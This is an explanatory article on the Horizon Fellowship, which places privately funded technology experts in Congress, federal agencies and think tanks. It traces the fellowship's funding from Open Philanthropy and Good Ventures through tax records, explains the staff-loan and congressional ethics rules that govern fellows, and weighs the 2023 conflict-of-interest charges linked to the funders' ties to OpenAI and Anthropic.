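# The Horizon Fellowship and the 2023 controversy over privately funded AI fellows in Washington

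## Where the fellowship came from and who pays for it

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, or Horizon, is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C. It trains people who know about artificial intelligence, biotechnology and other new technologies, then pays them to work full time in government or at think tanks, usually for a year or two. A fellow's workplace, called the host office here, may be a senator's staff, a congressional committee, a federal agency or a think tank, and it sets the fellow's tasks. The program began inside Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025), a grantmaker whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023, Politico reported on that origin and on the funders' ties to leading AI companies, and ethics specialists called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

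Much of the quarrel is about the funders' priorities. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Some concluded that they should fight malaria. Others chose to focus on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, and many of these rank advanced AI among the greatest of these risks. Moskovitz and Tuna pay for both kinds of work. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, their foundation's tax return for the year to June 2023, lists malnutrition treatment in Chad and cage-free egg projects in Asia alongside AI alignment research and Horizon.

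Horizon describes its purpose more modestly. It says government lacks people who understand the technology. Remco Zwetsloot, its co-founder, described how the idea began in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). In 2019 he was helping to hire staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Applicants who knew the technology often had no policy experience, which made them risky hires, so it was easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He looked for programs where he could send the technical applicants and found few.

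There is some evidence for the shortage besides Zwetsloot's word. When Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship, it cited demand for fellows from two older programs. TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected in 2020, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science had 100 offices interested in 30 congressional fellows in 2019. Those ratios are striking, but they don't show that the offices would pay for fellows themselves, since somebody else covers the salaries. Zwetsloot himself says that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that government needs permanent in-house expertise.

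### From a grantmaker's project to a separate nonprofit

Open Philanthropy's call for applicants, which closed on September 15, 2021, offered training, help finding a host office and a funded placement to people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society. The organizers described their aim more openly in *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. They said they wanted to grow the community working where US policy meets Open Philanthropy's "longtermism-motivated work". Longtermism is the view that effects on people who will live far in the future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

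The first class started in 2022 and had 15 members, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's announcement listed ten placements at think tanks, three in the executive branch and two in Congress, one with Senator Martin Heinrich and the other with a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Most of the first class went to think tanks, but nearly all the later criticism was about the program's fellows in Congress.

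Open Philanthropy set aside $2,869,940 for this class, or about $191,000 per fellow, including the costs of running the program. The money went partly to individual fellows and partly to host offices. Some of it probably appears in the Good Ventures return, which lists small fellowship grants to several think tanks that took fellows from the first class: $92,000 to the Brookings Institution, $45,000 to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and $9,750 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

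By his account, Zwetsloot ran the program independently of Open Philanthropy, which agreed to incubate it because he had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity to receive donations. He knew the grantmaker because it was also CSET's main funder. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson gave a matching account in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), saying that Horizon's staff started out as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. The call for applicants fits these accounts only loosely. It uses "we" to mean Open Philanthropy throughout, and renewing a fellowship required the agreement of Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host office. The consultants may well have written the call and decided on renewals on Open Philanthropy's behalf, and nothing published shows anyone else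 there choosing a fellow. But the program used Open Philanthropy's name and money, and on paper Open Philanthropy could veto extensions.

The handover from Open Philanthropy to Horizon took about a year. Zwetsloot and Joan Gass founded Horizon in 2022, and it began operating in 2023, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). The second class, due to start work in 2023, still applied through a post titled *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*. But Horizon told the tax authorities that in 2022 it had screened and reviewed applications for "its flagship fellowship program". These were almost certainly the same applicants. The old recruitment page, Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, now carries a note that the grantmaker no longer runs the program.

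### The grants, and why the years do not match

American charities file a public tax return, Form 990, each year, and grantmakers list their recipients in theirs. Several websites, including Grantable, compile these grants by recipient. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave the most ($11.8 million), followed by National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million), Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($6.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). No other funder gave more than $300,000 in total.

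Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy are, for this purpose, the same funder. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists Tuna as the foundation's president and Moskovitz as its secretary and treasurer. Good Ventures has no full-time staff and makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, according to OECD's *Good Ventures Foundation*. Its grant to Horizon was for "general support", so Horizon could spend the money as it saw fit.

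The compilation looks odd beside the returns that Horizon itself filed.

| Year | Contributions Horizon reported ($ million) | Grants Grantable dates to that year ($ million) | Horizon's spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11.94 | 6.55 | 0.22 |
| 2023 | 3.93 | 11.98 | 4.21 |
| 2024 | about 12.56 | 11.55 | 5.24 |
| Total | about 28.43 | 30.07 | 9.68 |

(The 2024 contributions are Horizon's total revenue less its investment income.)

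Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists Horizon's 2023 contributions as $3,930,916, a third of what Good Ventures appears to have given it that year. The figures differ because the two organizations use different accounting years. Good Ventures' fiscal year runs from July to June, so data sites label the grant 2023 because it fell in the year ending June 2023. Horizon uses the calendar year and received the money before the end of 2022.

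Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reproduces Horizon's 2022 return, which reports $11,937,990 in contributions. That is exactly the sum of the $11,837,990 Good Ventures grant and the $100,000 that Grantable lists from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The public copy hides donors' names, but a charity must also state how much of its support came from large donors' gifts in excess of 2 percent of the total. Horizon reported $11,599,230, the figure that a single gift of $11,837,990 would produce. It still held almost all of the year's income in cash on December 31. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* gives the correct amount for the gift but dates it to 2023, while Horizon's return records it in 2022.

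The Silicon Valley Community Foundation grant is harder to date. Grantable lists the $6,451,344 under 2022, but Good Ventures and the Action Fund account for all the money Horizon received that year. Horizon's total contributions in 2023 were smaller than the grant, so it can't all have arrived then. It could have been split between 2023 and 2024 only if some of the grants labeled 2024 reached Horizon in 2025. The amount may be right and the date wrong, or the entry may contain some other mistake. The $30.1 million is best read as approximate, because it exceeds the $29.4 million in total revenue, including interest, that Horizon reported for the three years.

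### What the shares do and do not reveal

By Grantable's figures, Good Ventures supplied 39 percent of the money. Its share of the contributions Horizon itself reported, which avoids the trouble over Silicon Valley, is about 42 percent. Neither figure includes the $2.9 million for the first class, which was paid out before Horizon was taking in grants of its own. With that money included, Open Philanthropy's recommendations account for roughly 47 percent of the known money behind the fellowship through 2024. The true share may be higher, since in October 2023 Open Philanthropy's spokesperson would not say how much more it had spent on fellows since the first class, because the number was still "in flux".

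The share also changed considerably over time. Good Ventures provided 99 percent of Horizon's contributions in 2022, and Grantable lists no further grant from it in the next two years. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what portion of Horizon's current funding came from its first funder. The answer would have depended on whether one counted money left over from earlier years. New gifts and interest slightly more than covered Horizon's costs in 2023, so on one reading the fellows then in the Senate cost Good Ventures nothing. But Horizon also began that year with $11.7 million in reserve, virtually all of it from Good ventures, and that reserve allowed it to promise two-year placements. Horizon spent $9.7 million in its first three years, less than Good Ventures' 2022 grant.

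Most of the rest, about 59 percent of Grantable's total, came through organizations that run donor-advised funds: National Philanthropic Trust, Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Vanguard Charitable and, for much smaller sums, Daffy and a Morgan Stanley trust. A donor-advised fund works like a charitable bank account. The donor hands money to the sponsor, takes the tax deduction at once, and later suggests which charities should receive it. Legally the sponsor makes the grant, so the sponsor's name goes on the tax return and the donor's need not appear anywhere. (Some sponsors also give from money of their own, so the 59 percent is an upper estimate as well as a rough one.)

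These returns therefore show the sponsor and the amount, but little about the donors. The stated purposes don't help, since National Philanthropic Trust listed its $7.5 million as "health" and Silicon Valley Community Foundation listed its grant as "education". Each sum could have come from one donor or many, and the donors could be employees of AI companies, critics of AI companies, or people with no connection to the industry. They could even include Moskovitz and Tuna, giving privately. Good Ventures told the tax authorities that in the year of its Horizon grant it put no money into a donor-advised fund that it or its insiders could direct, but that statement covers only the foundation and only that year. The couple's known share is therefore a minimum, though there is no evidence that they gave more.

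Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. That may be true, but apart from Good Ventures and the Action Fund, the donors outsiders can name gave too little to settle the question. The Guardian of Angels Foundation gave $250,000 over two years, Giving What We Can USA about $105,000, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation $75,000 and the Maurice Amado Foundation $25,000. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, which is not on Grantable's list, as one would expect if the fund is an account at one of the sponsors.

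### Donor rules and the board

Horizon's main safeguard is its fundraising policy. Zwetsloot said that Horizon works independently of its donors and turns down anyone who seems to want to fund the fellowship to bring about specific policy outcomes. According to fundsforNGOs, a secondary source, Horizon also takes no corporate or government money.

These rules exclude fewer donors than they might seem to. They bar gifts from a company but not from a person who owns part of one. The test of "specific policy outcomes" would rule out a donor who wanted a particular licensing law, but not one who wanted more people in Washington who worry about existential risk. The second is much closer to the aim Open Philanthropy stated in 2021. The policy does not address whether that kind of aim is objectionable, which is a fair question, since every foundation that trains people for public life has some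 view about which people are needed.

The board that enforces the policy has changed since 2022. Its three voting directors that year were Zwetsloot, Gass and Helen Toner, a CSET colleague of Zwetsloot's who was then on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Horizon counted one of the three as independent. Zwetsloot and Gass, Horizon's two paid executives, were therefore a majority of the board that oversaw them in the year of the Good Ventures grant.

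Cause IQ also lists Michael Kratsios as a director, without giving dates. He was the US government's chief technology officer in Donald Trump's first term, then worked at the AI data company Scale AI, and returned to the White House in 2025 to head its Office of Science and Technology Policy. His role at Horizon makes it hard to see the organization as purely a project of effective altruists. Grantable's summary of the 2024 return lists neither him nor Toner as a director. A return should name everyone who served at any point in the year, so Kratsios had probably left by the end of 2023, well before he returned to the White House. The 2024 board consisted of Zwetsloot, Gass and four unpaid directors from outside the staff. The Washington Examiner reported that Jason Matheny also sat for a time on a separate advisory board. Matheny founded CSET and now runs the RAND Corporation, a think tank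 that has hosted Horizon fellows.

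## How a fellow is chosen, trained, placed and paid

Applications for the Horizon fellows who start work in the summer of 2027 closed on August 30, 2026. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's terms for its students. Horizon selects the fellows, and then fellows and host offices choose each other.

### From application to desk

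Horizon looks for people who know a technology well from a job, a degree, research or serious study on their own. Applicants don't need policy experience. They must have the right to work in the United States and be willing to live in the Washington area, according to a listing on the Rutgers University jobs site. The selection process includes written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November 2026.

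Horizon accepts fellows at three levels. A junior fellow typically has less than three years of full-time work experience and no PhD, while an ordinary fellow has at least three years of relevant experience or a PhD. For 2027, Horizon added a senior level for people with 12 or more years of experience, who may lead projects or advise senior officials. Each applicant also chooses a track in the executive branch, Congress or think tanks. Training and matching work the same way on every track, but junior fellows can currently go only to think tanks.

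Training takes about ten weeks, from January to March. It is remote and part-time, so people can keep their jobs. Fellows learn how the federal government works and practice writing memos and analyzing policy, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting dozens of people who work on technology policy.

Fellows look for a host office in April and May, and decide which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews, and most fellows get more than one offer. Zwetsloot likewise said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Placements last six months for junior fellows and a year for everyone else, with a possible second term. Horizon's terms leave supervision entirely to the host. Senator Heinrich's office similarly said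 that its fellow always worked under senior aides and legislative staff.

Horizon starts paying a salary when the placement begins. In 2023 fellows earned $105,000 a year and junior fellows $70,000. For the 2026 cohort the rates were $113,000 and $75,000, plus $15,000 toward health care, according to Opportunity Desk (2025), a site that lists fellowships and scholarships. The 2027 rates are $130,000 for fellows, $78,000 for junior fellows (who will earn about half of that in six months) and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. All three groups also get $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. An ordinary fellow can cost Horizon $153,000 in the first year, not counting training or staff.

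If a donor influenced the program, it would more likely be through admissions than through a fellow's daily tasks, which the host office sets. A small change in what reviewers look for would change who ends up in government, without anyone having to instruct a fellow. Whether the program ever favored applicants worried about existential risk is disputed. Horizon also picks the training material, decides which introductions to make, and pays for second terms. A fellow might also hesitate to offend a funder that supports many of the think tanks where he or she could work next. These are inferences from how the program is built, and showing that any donor had used such openings would take separate evidence.

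### The law on lending staff to agencies

Federal employees generally can't take a salary from anyone else for their government work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) allows an exception by letting state and local governments, universities and certain nonprofits lend staff to a federal agency for up to two years, which the agency can extend by two more. Borrowed staff usually work "on detail", meaning they remain the lender's employees. *Title 5* of the U.S. Code allows these loans with or without reimbursement by the agency, so a nonprofit may pay the whole cost.

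That is legal, but not the usual arrangement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 53 loan agreements for *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022). The agencies it studied most often repaid the lender for all or most of the person's salary and benefits. Horizon reportedly takes no government money, so an agency presumably gets its fellows for free. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advises in *Intergovernment Personnel Act* that the side that benefits more from a loan should pay more of the cost, unless it can't afford to. Horizon's willingness to pay the full cost is only weak evidence that it expects to benefit, because a charity that exists to supply government with expertise would do the same.

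A person on detail has to follow most of the ethics laws that bind regular agency staff. The most important one here makes it a crime to take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect one's own finances or those of one's outside employer, which for a Horizon fellow is Horizon. A fellow who still owned shares in an AI company could not work on a contract with that company. As GAO describes it, the rule does not extend to the finances of the employer's donors, so it would not by itself stop a fellow from working on something that affected a donor's investments.

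The agencies in the GAO review ran their own background checks, looked at candidates' financial disclosures and gave each borrowed worker a supervisor, but none wrote the formal performance evaluations that permanent staff receive. Some posts require the borrowed worker to file a financial disclosure report.

Two of the IPA rules fit Horizon awkwardly. A person must have held a career position with the lender for at least 90 days before a loan begins, but Horizon's fellows train part-time, often while working for someone else, and Horizon pays them a salary only once the placement starts. OPM also tells agencies that loans are not a way to help people change careers, and that agencies should not offer permanent jobs to the people they borrow, but Horizon advertises its fellowship as a way to launch a career in public service.

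The mismatch may simply mean that Horizon hires its executive branch fellows earlier than its general terms suggest, or places them under another legal authority. The 2027 posting does not name the authority Horizon uses. It is reasonable to ask Horizon about the mismatch, but it is not proof of a violation.

Either side can also end a loan at any time, and it ends automatically if the person stops working for the lender. So the host office controls the fellow's work, but Horizon could still withdraw a fellow placed under the IPA.

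Nobody keeps a full count of these loans. The Department of Energy told GAO that 53 people had come to it under the IPA between fiscal year 2016 and June 2019, while OPM's database listed one. The counts differ because agencies must report people they formally appoint but not people on detail, and all the agencies in the review used details. GAO recommended that OPM collect the missing numbers. OPM refused, saying this would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the program. OPM's *Appendix* on open recommendations for the 2026 budget year shows that it still planned no action. Most of the agencies kept good records of their own. Someone who wanted to count Horizon fellows on loan could ask each agency or rely on Horizon's list.

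### Congress has separate rules

Politico wrote that the IPA lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government". This appears to be wrong about Capitol Hill. The IPA covers loans of staff to a "Federal agency". The U.S. Code's definition of that term lists executive agencies, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden, but not congressional committees or the offices of senators and representatives. OPM may add "other similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is not much like the bodies listed.

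Politico was right that outsiders may pay congressional fellows. The permission comes from the House and Senate themselves and has different conditions. In the Senate, a fellowship must be mainly for the fellow's education, not for getting the office's official work done. The supervising senator decides whether a program passes that test, according to a Senate Ethics Committee guide for office administrators (2021). A fellow who works full time for more than 90 days must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct, as the committee explains in *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*.

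This is nearly the reverse of OPM's advice, which puts the two organizations' interests ahead of the individual's. Horizon describes its program in a way that suits both approaches, saying that fellows give the government knowledge it lacks and also start new careers. Both can be true, but a Senate office has to be able to say that the fellow's new career matters more.

Both chambers also restrict what fellows may work on. According to *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), Senate fellows may not work on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them, and they must avoid even the appearance of a conflict. House offices should not give a fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsoring organization, apart from broadening the fellow's own knowledge.

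How these rules apply to Horizon depends on who counts as the sponsor. If it is Horizon alone, a fellow can probably help with an AI bill, because Horizon is a nonprofit with no AI product to protect. If the sponsor includes Horizon's donors, some of whom have invested in AI companies, the same work is much harder to defend. The rules as POGO quotes them were written with companies and trade groups in mind, and they don't settle who counts as the sponsor of a charity funded by investors.

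The Senate and the House also have different disclosure rules. Under the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, a supervisor must report on anyone who works in the Senate for more than four weeks on outside pay. Offices file the form when the fellow arrives, every quarter, and when the fellow leaves. According to POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, the form gives the source and amount of the pay, and the House has no similar requirement. A Horizon fellow's form would presumably list Horizon as the source, so a reader would have to look up Horizon's funding separately to learn about Good Ventures.

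Think tanks are private employers, so neither the IPA nor the congressional rules govern fellows who work there. Any limits come from the think tank's own policies and its agreement with Horizon.

### How many fellows, and what became of them

The program grew from 15 people in its first class to more than 85 fellows and alumni by the time of Horizon's posting for the 2026 cohort, which appears in PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. A year later the total was over 100. That is fast growth for a program of this kind, but the total includes people at think tanks and people who have since left, so it is much larger than the number working in government at any one time.

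Horizon used to report that it had placed 100 percent of its fellows. The 2027 posting says "nearly 100%", which suggests that at least one fellow did not find a host. The rate is so high partly because Horizon picks people it expects offices to want and pays their salaries.

The career figures have changed in a similar way. For the 2026 cohort, Horizon reported that all its alumni were in policy jobs or graduate study. It now reports that over 90 percent moved into full-time policy and government roles after the fellowship. Some of this apparent drop may come from the newer wording, which leaves out graduate students.

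Horizon also credits its programs as a whole with over 150 career moves, but that number should not be counted as the fellowship's record, because the other programs serve different people. The Career Accelerator, for instance, offers short-term funding and connections to students and professionals who want to move into AI policy. The La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) refers anyone who mainly wants a full-time placement of one or two years to the fellowship instead.

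Some fellows would surely have gone into policy without Horizon, since they had applied to a policy fellowship and been selected over other applicants. The best available evidence that the program made a difference comes from Founders Pledge, which advises donors on where to give. All the fellows it interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Their answers have some value as evidence, but they were looking back on a program that had paid them, and Founders Pledge itself thought it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

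A better test would be to count how many applicants who narrowly missed a place were working in policy a few years later. The fellowship's 90 percent would look impressive next to 20 percent, but modest next to 80 percent. Horizon's recruitment figures don't include this comparison.

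## What Politico reported in October 2023, and the replies

On October 13, 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Congress was then working out how to regulate AI, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for help. Bordelon reported that all three had a Horizon fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to get a government license to develop advanced AI.

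### Where the fellows worked and what they did there

Politico asked six congressional offices about their fellows.

| Host office | Fellow's field | The office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Heinrich (D-N.M.) | AI | The senator decides policy, and senior staff supervise the fellow |
| Sen. Rounds (R-S.D.) | AI | No response |
| Sen. Young (R-Ind.) | Biosecurity | "Limited involvement" in AI; mainly helps with Young's work on a biotechnology commission |
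| Sen. Blumenthal (D-Conn.) | AI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing; the senator makes his own decisions |
| House Science Committee | AI | Works under policy staff on the committee's AI priorities, including innovation and competitiveness |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | Worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes some AI research provisions; the committee has since hired the fellow |

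Other current and former fellows were at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks including RAND and CSET.

The placements are well documented, and Horizon listed many of them on its own website. Someone other than the taxpayer was paying the fellows' salaries. Photographs from the Senate's AI Insight Forum in September 2023, a meeting of senators, researchers and technology executives that was closed to the press, show at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich. Those fellows had access that most people in Washington did not. But the two senators were leading the Senate's work on AI, so it would have been odder if they had left their AI staff outside.

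Bordelon wrote that fellows on Capitol Hill "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". His main evidence was a web page on which Open Philanthropy told applicants that congressional fellows would do things like draft legislation, educate members of Congress, prepare for hearings and build coalitions. These are ordinary duties for congressional staff, and the page shows only what the funder expected of fellows in general. Some fellows probably did work on bills, but the article does not trace any bill, or any clause of one, to a fellow.

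The offices' answers don't settle the question either. An office has an obvious reason to play down the role of an outsider paid by someone else. A senator can be "the decider", as Heinrich's spokesperson put it, and still have a fellow write the first draft and choose which experts to call. Only the House Science Committee plainly confirmed that its fellow was working on its current AI agenda.

Four days later, Lazzaro (2023), in the Fortune newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, dropped Bordelon's hedge and wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" and that its fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". Lazzaro added no new evidence about the fellows, but she offered a useful comparison. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times what Open Philanthropy set aside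 for the first class of fellows. The two kinds of spending buy different access, because fellows work inside the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings.

### Did the funders have a conflict of interest?

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the watchdog group POGO, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He said they also should not draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could conceivably gain. "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress," he said, and called it a conflict of interest.

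Stretton's charge depends on the links between Horizon's first funder and two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The tie to OpenAI began in 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, $30 million over three years. In return, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety and governance work. The grant page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016, and Asana and OpenAI still shared a board member in 2023.

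The ties to Anthropic involved both money and family. The Amodeis left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, where Dario became chief executive and Daniela president. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. By the time of the article, Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei and was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. He had also been the program officer for the fellowship in 2021. That is arguably the most direct link, but the article does not mention it. Anthropic has since hired Karnofsky, as Fortune reported.

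Besides Toner's seat on both boards, Horizon had a connection to OpenAI through Zwetsloot. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in November 2023 that he had worked there as a contractor for a few months after his doctorate.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that it was "misguided" to think the organization, its funders or its grantees were motivated by money. He said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that the OpenAI grant supported safety work and was not an equity investment. He was right that it was not an equity investment, but his description of its purpose was looser, because Open Philanthropy had called the grant "general support". Open Philanthropy hoped the grant would give it a say in how OpenAI approached safety. Moskovitz said that he had invested in Anthropic to promote safety and that any returns would go back into his philanthropy.

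These denials are plausible. Moskovitz was worth nearly $19 billion and had been giving his fortune away for years, so paying junior Senate staff would be a strange way to enrich him. Open Philanthropy also funded AI safety work before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out, so its interest in AI safety can't have started with the investments.

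But the denials address only part of the charge. A person's position can give them a conflict of interest even if they never act on it or feel tempted to. Stretton was also objecting to policy interests, and Open Philanthropy plainly had those, since it wanted the US government to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. It could have wanted particular laws even if it did not want to make money.

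Stretton's standard is very strict. If fellows had to avoid every topic on which a backer could conceivably gain, a foundation devoted to cancer research could not pay for a doctor to advise a health committee. Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund technology fellows in Congress. That shows Horizon's model is normal in Washington, though not that it is a good idea. Horizon's case differs because of the investment in Anthropic, a company that the new rules would have governed.

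In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth around $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The transfer largely resolves the concern that he might profit personally, but it does less to resolve the concern about institutional ties, because his philanthropy will now have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Those ties may grow. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* described the grantmaker, under its new name, as a favorite of Anthropic executives and likely to receive much of the money that staff will donate if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. None of this shows that Anthropic money has reached Horizon.

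Another concern was that some fellows had worked for AI companies. Blumenthal's fellow came to the Senate straight from OpenAI, according to his biography on Horizon's website. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked whether this revolving door gave the largest companies too much influence, Zwetsloot replied that former employees don't necessarily support their old employers, and that some are "quite critical based on what they've seen". His reply seems right but incomplete. People who understand frontier AI have often worked at the companies that build it, and a rule against hiring them would leave Congress more dependent on the companies' lobbyists. A more pointed question is whether a fellow still holds shares in a former employer or hopes to return there. Neither Politico nor the Chronicle reported whether Blumenthal's fellow had kept any stake in OpenAI.

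### Was the source of the money hidden?

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, setting up a supposedly independent foundation to supply congressional offices with foreign policy experts.

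Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that they were separate. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the plan had always been to start a new organization with Open Philanthropy as one funder among several. He said the early grants gave Horizon "some runway", but it now had to raise money widely.

The public record is mostly evidence against "masking," which implies an intention to hide. Open Philanthropy recruited two classes under its own name and published the first fellows' names, where each of them worked, and what the class cost. A Senate aide could have found out in a few minutes who had started the program.

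Skaggs has a better case about what happened after the handover. From then on, a host office dealt with Horizon, whose name doesn't indicate who funds it. The relationship was public, but its size in 2023 was not, because neither organization gave Politico current figures. Levine explained that some fellows might extend for a second year, but that would have been a good reason to give a range.

The comparison with AIPAC is useful but imperfect. A legally separate funder can still care about the result, and most people would want to know if a lobbying group backed their senator's adviser on the Middle East. But AIPAC asks Congress for specific votes, while Horizon says it takes no policy positions, and Skaggs offered no evidence that it did.

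### Did the program select for belief in existential risk?

Spokespeople for both organizations told Politico that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks from AI. But Bordelon then found a Google document, which Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. In it, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its concern with global catastrophes and with how technology will affect the world in the long run. It also said that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's page about the program no longer included this language.

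The document is weak evidence by itself, since an offer to consider people who share an interest does not exclude anyone else. The original call for applicants, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, is much stronger evidence. It listed three things the organizers would "largely be looking for": first "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", then aptitude for policy work, then technical expertise. The organizers also asked on the application form how a candidate's plans fit Open Philanthropy's goals. A year later, they used nearly the same criteria for the second class, but dropped the word "longtermist" and referred to priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks.

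The second class started work in 2023, so the fellows in the article had come through one of those two rounds. The fellows in the Senate that October had therefore applied to a program that said it wanted people whose priorities were close to its funder's, regardless of what Horizon did once it ran admissions under its own name.

There are two ways to defend the denial. First, it was in the present tense, and may have accurately described how Horizon was choosing its next class. Second, people can be interested in a problem without holding a particular belief about it. A footnote in the 2021 call welcomed people who had never worked on longtermist causes, provided they were interested in doing so in future. Someone could meet that condition and still think AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, just as someone can study nuclear war without expecting one.

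The program seems to have admitted some skeptics. An anonymous source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views about effective altruism, and the paper noted that some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. The source is friendly to Horizon, but the essays are public. They show that the filter did not exclude every skeptic, but not how many were admitted or whether the mix would have been different without it. The claim that nobody screened for belief is still hard to accept for the first two classes. A narrower claim, that the program favored people interested in long-term risks but did not require them to reach any particular conclusion, would fit all the evidence.

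### Existential risk, present harms and AI licensing

The critics with the most AI expertise worried more about what Congress would discuss than about who would profit. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had attended the September forum. She told Politico that the focus on existential dangers would draw lawmakers away from harms that existing systems already cause, such as bias, misinformation, copyright violations and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the talk of catastrophe "speculative science fiction".

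The critics' argument holds only if attention to one kind of risk comes at the expense of another. Venkatasubramanian defended this premise by saying that Congress has a very short attention span for technology, so "we get one shot" before lawmakers move on. A spokesperson for RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks along with the others. Both could be right, since analysts have time for more subjects than Congress does. But a fellow also gives an office more hours to spend on AI, which might let it cover more topics.

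The little that is known about the fellows' work doesn't suggest a campaign about extinction. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa, biotechnology research in Russia and the government's free COVID test program. The equity auditing is the kind of work Raji wanted more of. But Zwetsloot chose the examples himself, and the critics' case depends most on the fellows in Schumer's circle. The article quotes none of the fellows.

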